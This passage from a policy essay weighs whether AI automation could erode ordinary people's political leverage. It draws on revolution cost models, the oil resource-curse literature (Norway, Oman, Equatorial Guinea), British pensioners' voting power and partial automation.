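A stronger army would have a similar effect. If m is still 0.3 but rebels can fail, and lose everything when they do, revolution is worth 15 times its chance of success, so it stops being worthwhile once that chance falls below two thirds.

However, AI could also leave people with less to lose. If it devalued poor people's skills so much that each poor person owned only 0.5 units, doing nothing would be worth just 5. Revolution would be worth 6.75 even if only 15% of the capital survived, so the elite would again have to concede something. An elite protected by AI would be safest if it kept everyone else fairly comfortable, in which case they would be disempowered in relative rather than absolute terms.

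These calculations concern people trying to win new rights. The model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once people have it, so it can't be used to judge whether existing voters would keep theirs. Voters have some protection, because a government that wants to remove their rights has to overcome courts, rival parties and habits of obeying the law. But such protection didn't save the French workers who lost the vote in 1850. A government could also let people keep the vote but ignore what they want.

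Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries with more privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. That is a weak test, since neither the Hyde Park rioters nor the German strikers of 1920 relied on guns. Von Knebel gives more weight to mass armies and educated workers. That explanation wouldn't help the optimists much, because AI could make both less necessary too.

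### What happened in countries with oil

Rentier states, most of them oil exporters, are the best available test of these arguments. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were more likely to be authoritarian, including outside the Middle East. Other minerals had a similar effect, but non-mineral commodities did not.

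Ross tested three explanations, and each has a parallel in the argument about AI:

- Oil money lets governments keep taxes low and buy support.
- It pays for stronger security forces.
- It makes a country richer without the social changes that usually accompany industry.

Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparing different countries can't show how oil affects any one of them, since a monarchy might have been authoritarian long before it produced oil. They instead followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not undermine democracy or make transitions to it less complete.

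Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, then re-examined the same data, which goes back to 1800. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but found a pronounced curse since about 1980. Foreign companies had taken much of the oil money until governments seized control of it in the 1970s, which could plausibly explain the change. However, researchers can find patterns more easily if they choose a dividing date after seeing the data. Latin America doesn't fit the theory well either. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning found that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours.

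A later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, but weaker evidence that it destroys well-established democracies. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study in which most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Norway is the best-known example. All Norwegian adults could vote by 1913, decades before oil companies found the country's first major field in 1969. The government has since saved over $1.7 trillion in a public fund, or more than $300,000 per person, and Norway is still one of the world's most democratic countries. This is good evidence that strong institutions can manage a huge income that doesn't depend on taxing workers. But oil provides only about 30% of the government's revenue, and Norway still needs its people as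 workers, soldiers and officials. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* also objected to its comparison of Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, because the two countries differ in too many other ways.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea are more closely comparable. Both had oil and gas income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute differences like this to threats of revolt, which gave some rulers a reason to spend money on their people. Omanis' living standards rose greatly, but they gained very little influence over their government. Drago and Laine doubt that people would gain even that much under advanced AI, because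 surveillance could expose a revolt before it became dangerous.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overlooks such differences when it says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, but the paper's proposal doesn't depend on it. The paper proposes that governments start taxing AI now, while they still have reasons to care what their citizens need.

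The comparison with oil also assumes that a government can tax the AI companies' profits. Most countries have no leading AI company, so if foreign AI systems replaced their workers, their governments would lose income tax revenue and might get little in return. Boix expects poorer countries to suffer most, because companies with fully automated factories would have no reason to go abroad for cheap labour.

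### Why do pensioners still have power?

British pensioners are a strong counterexample to the view that people lose power when nobody needs their work. In July 2024 the new Labour government withdrew a winter heating payment from about ten million pensioners, who could not strike but could vote. After widespread anger and heavy losses in local elections, the government announced in June 2025 that about nine million would get the payment back.

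Older people vote at higher rates than the young, according to Boix's figures for Finland, France and Britain. He also suggests that the cost of supporting more pensioners may have limited what the main parties could offer everyone else.

Neither pensioners nor unemployed people work, yet politicians usually treat pensioners more generously. So how well politicians treat people can't depend only on whether their work is needed. Pensioners benefit from high voter turnout and from the belief that they have earned their pensions. Roosevelt relied on that belief when he made workers pay towards their own pensions. People who had never had a job couldn't claim to have earned support in the same way.

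Workers can help pensioners defend elections, however. A government that cancelled an election would also take the vote from nurses, soldiers and power-station engineers, who could bring the country to a halt. Many workers support generous pensions, too, because their parents receive them and they expect to receive them themselves. If AI did all the work, nobody could strike on everyone else's behalf.

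Nearly 30% of Japan's people are over 65, and its elections are secure. But more than half the population still works, so Japan is only a partial test and doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody did. At best, the example of pensioners shows that people can keep their influence for decades after they stop working, as long as elections remain fair.

### If AI does only part of the work

Under partial automation, ordinary people's power would depend on who still had work. In what Boix calls quasi-automation, firms need only a small, highly paid group, whose members might side with the owners against higher taxes. If AI replaced office staff but not nurses, drivers, electricians and police officers, the government would still depend on people from ordinary families. Those workers might even gain leverage, since one strike could idle a lot of expensive machinery. But they might use that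 leverage only for themselves, as many craft unions did.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a more hopeful view, in which AI takes over some tasks within most jobs and makes workers more productive. People would then remain complements to machines and keep most of the bargaining power that past reforms rested on.

Evidence from 2026 fits this view better than it fits full automation. Many workers use AI, but for few of their main tasks, and unemployment in the United States was still low in the spring. Actors and health care workers won limits on AI through their unions, so employers evidently still needed them. The longer trend is less comforting. Boix cites estimates that labour's share of American income fell from about 64% in the postwar decades to 58% from the mid-1980s onwards, well before chatbots existed.

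Military and police work is harder to judge from employment figures. Von Knebel thinks drones are unlikely to replace all soldiers soon, but they already reduce the number an army needs. Automation has gone further in surveillance. According to Boix, China had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017, and many could turn the features of passers-by into data. A government can therefore come to depend less on willing police officers while most people still have jobs.

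Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on company profits provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 75% of government revenue in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies grew to provide 30% of revenue, as oil does in Norway, a strong democracy could probably cope. Even a 75% share might not end democracy. Timor-Leste has held competitive elections since it became independent in 2002, although oil and gas supplied most of its government's revenue for much of that time. But its government still needed people to work as officials, police officers and soldiers.
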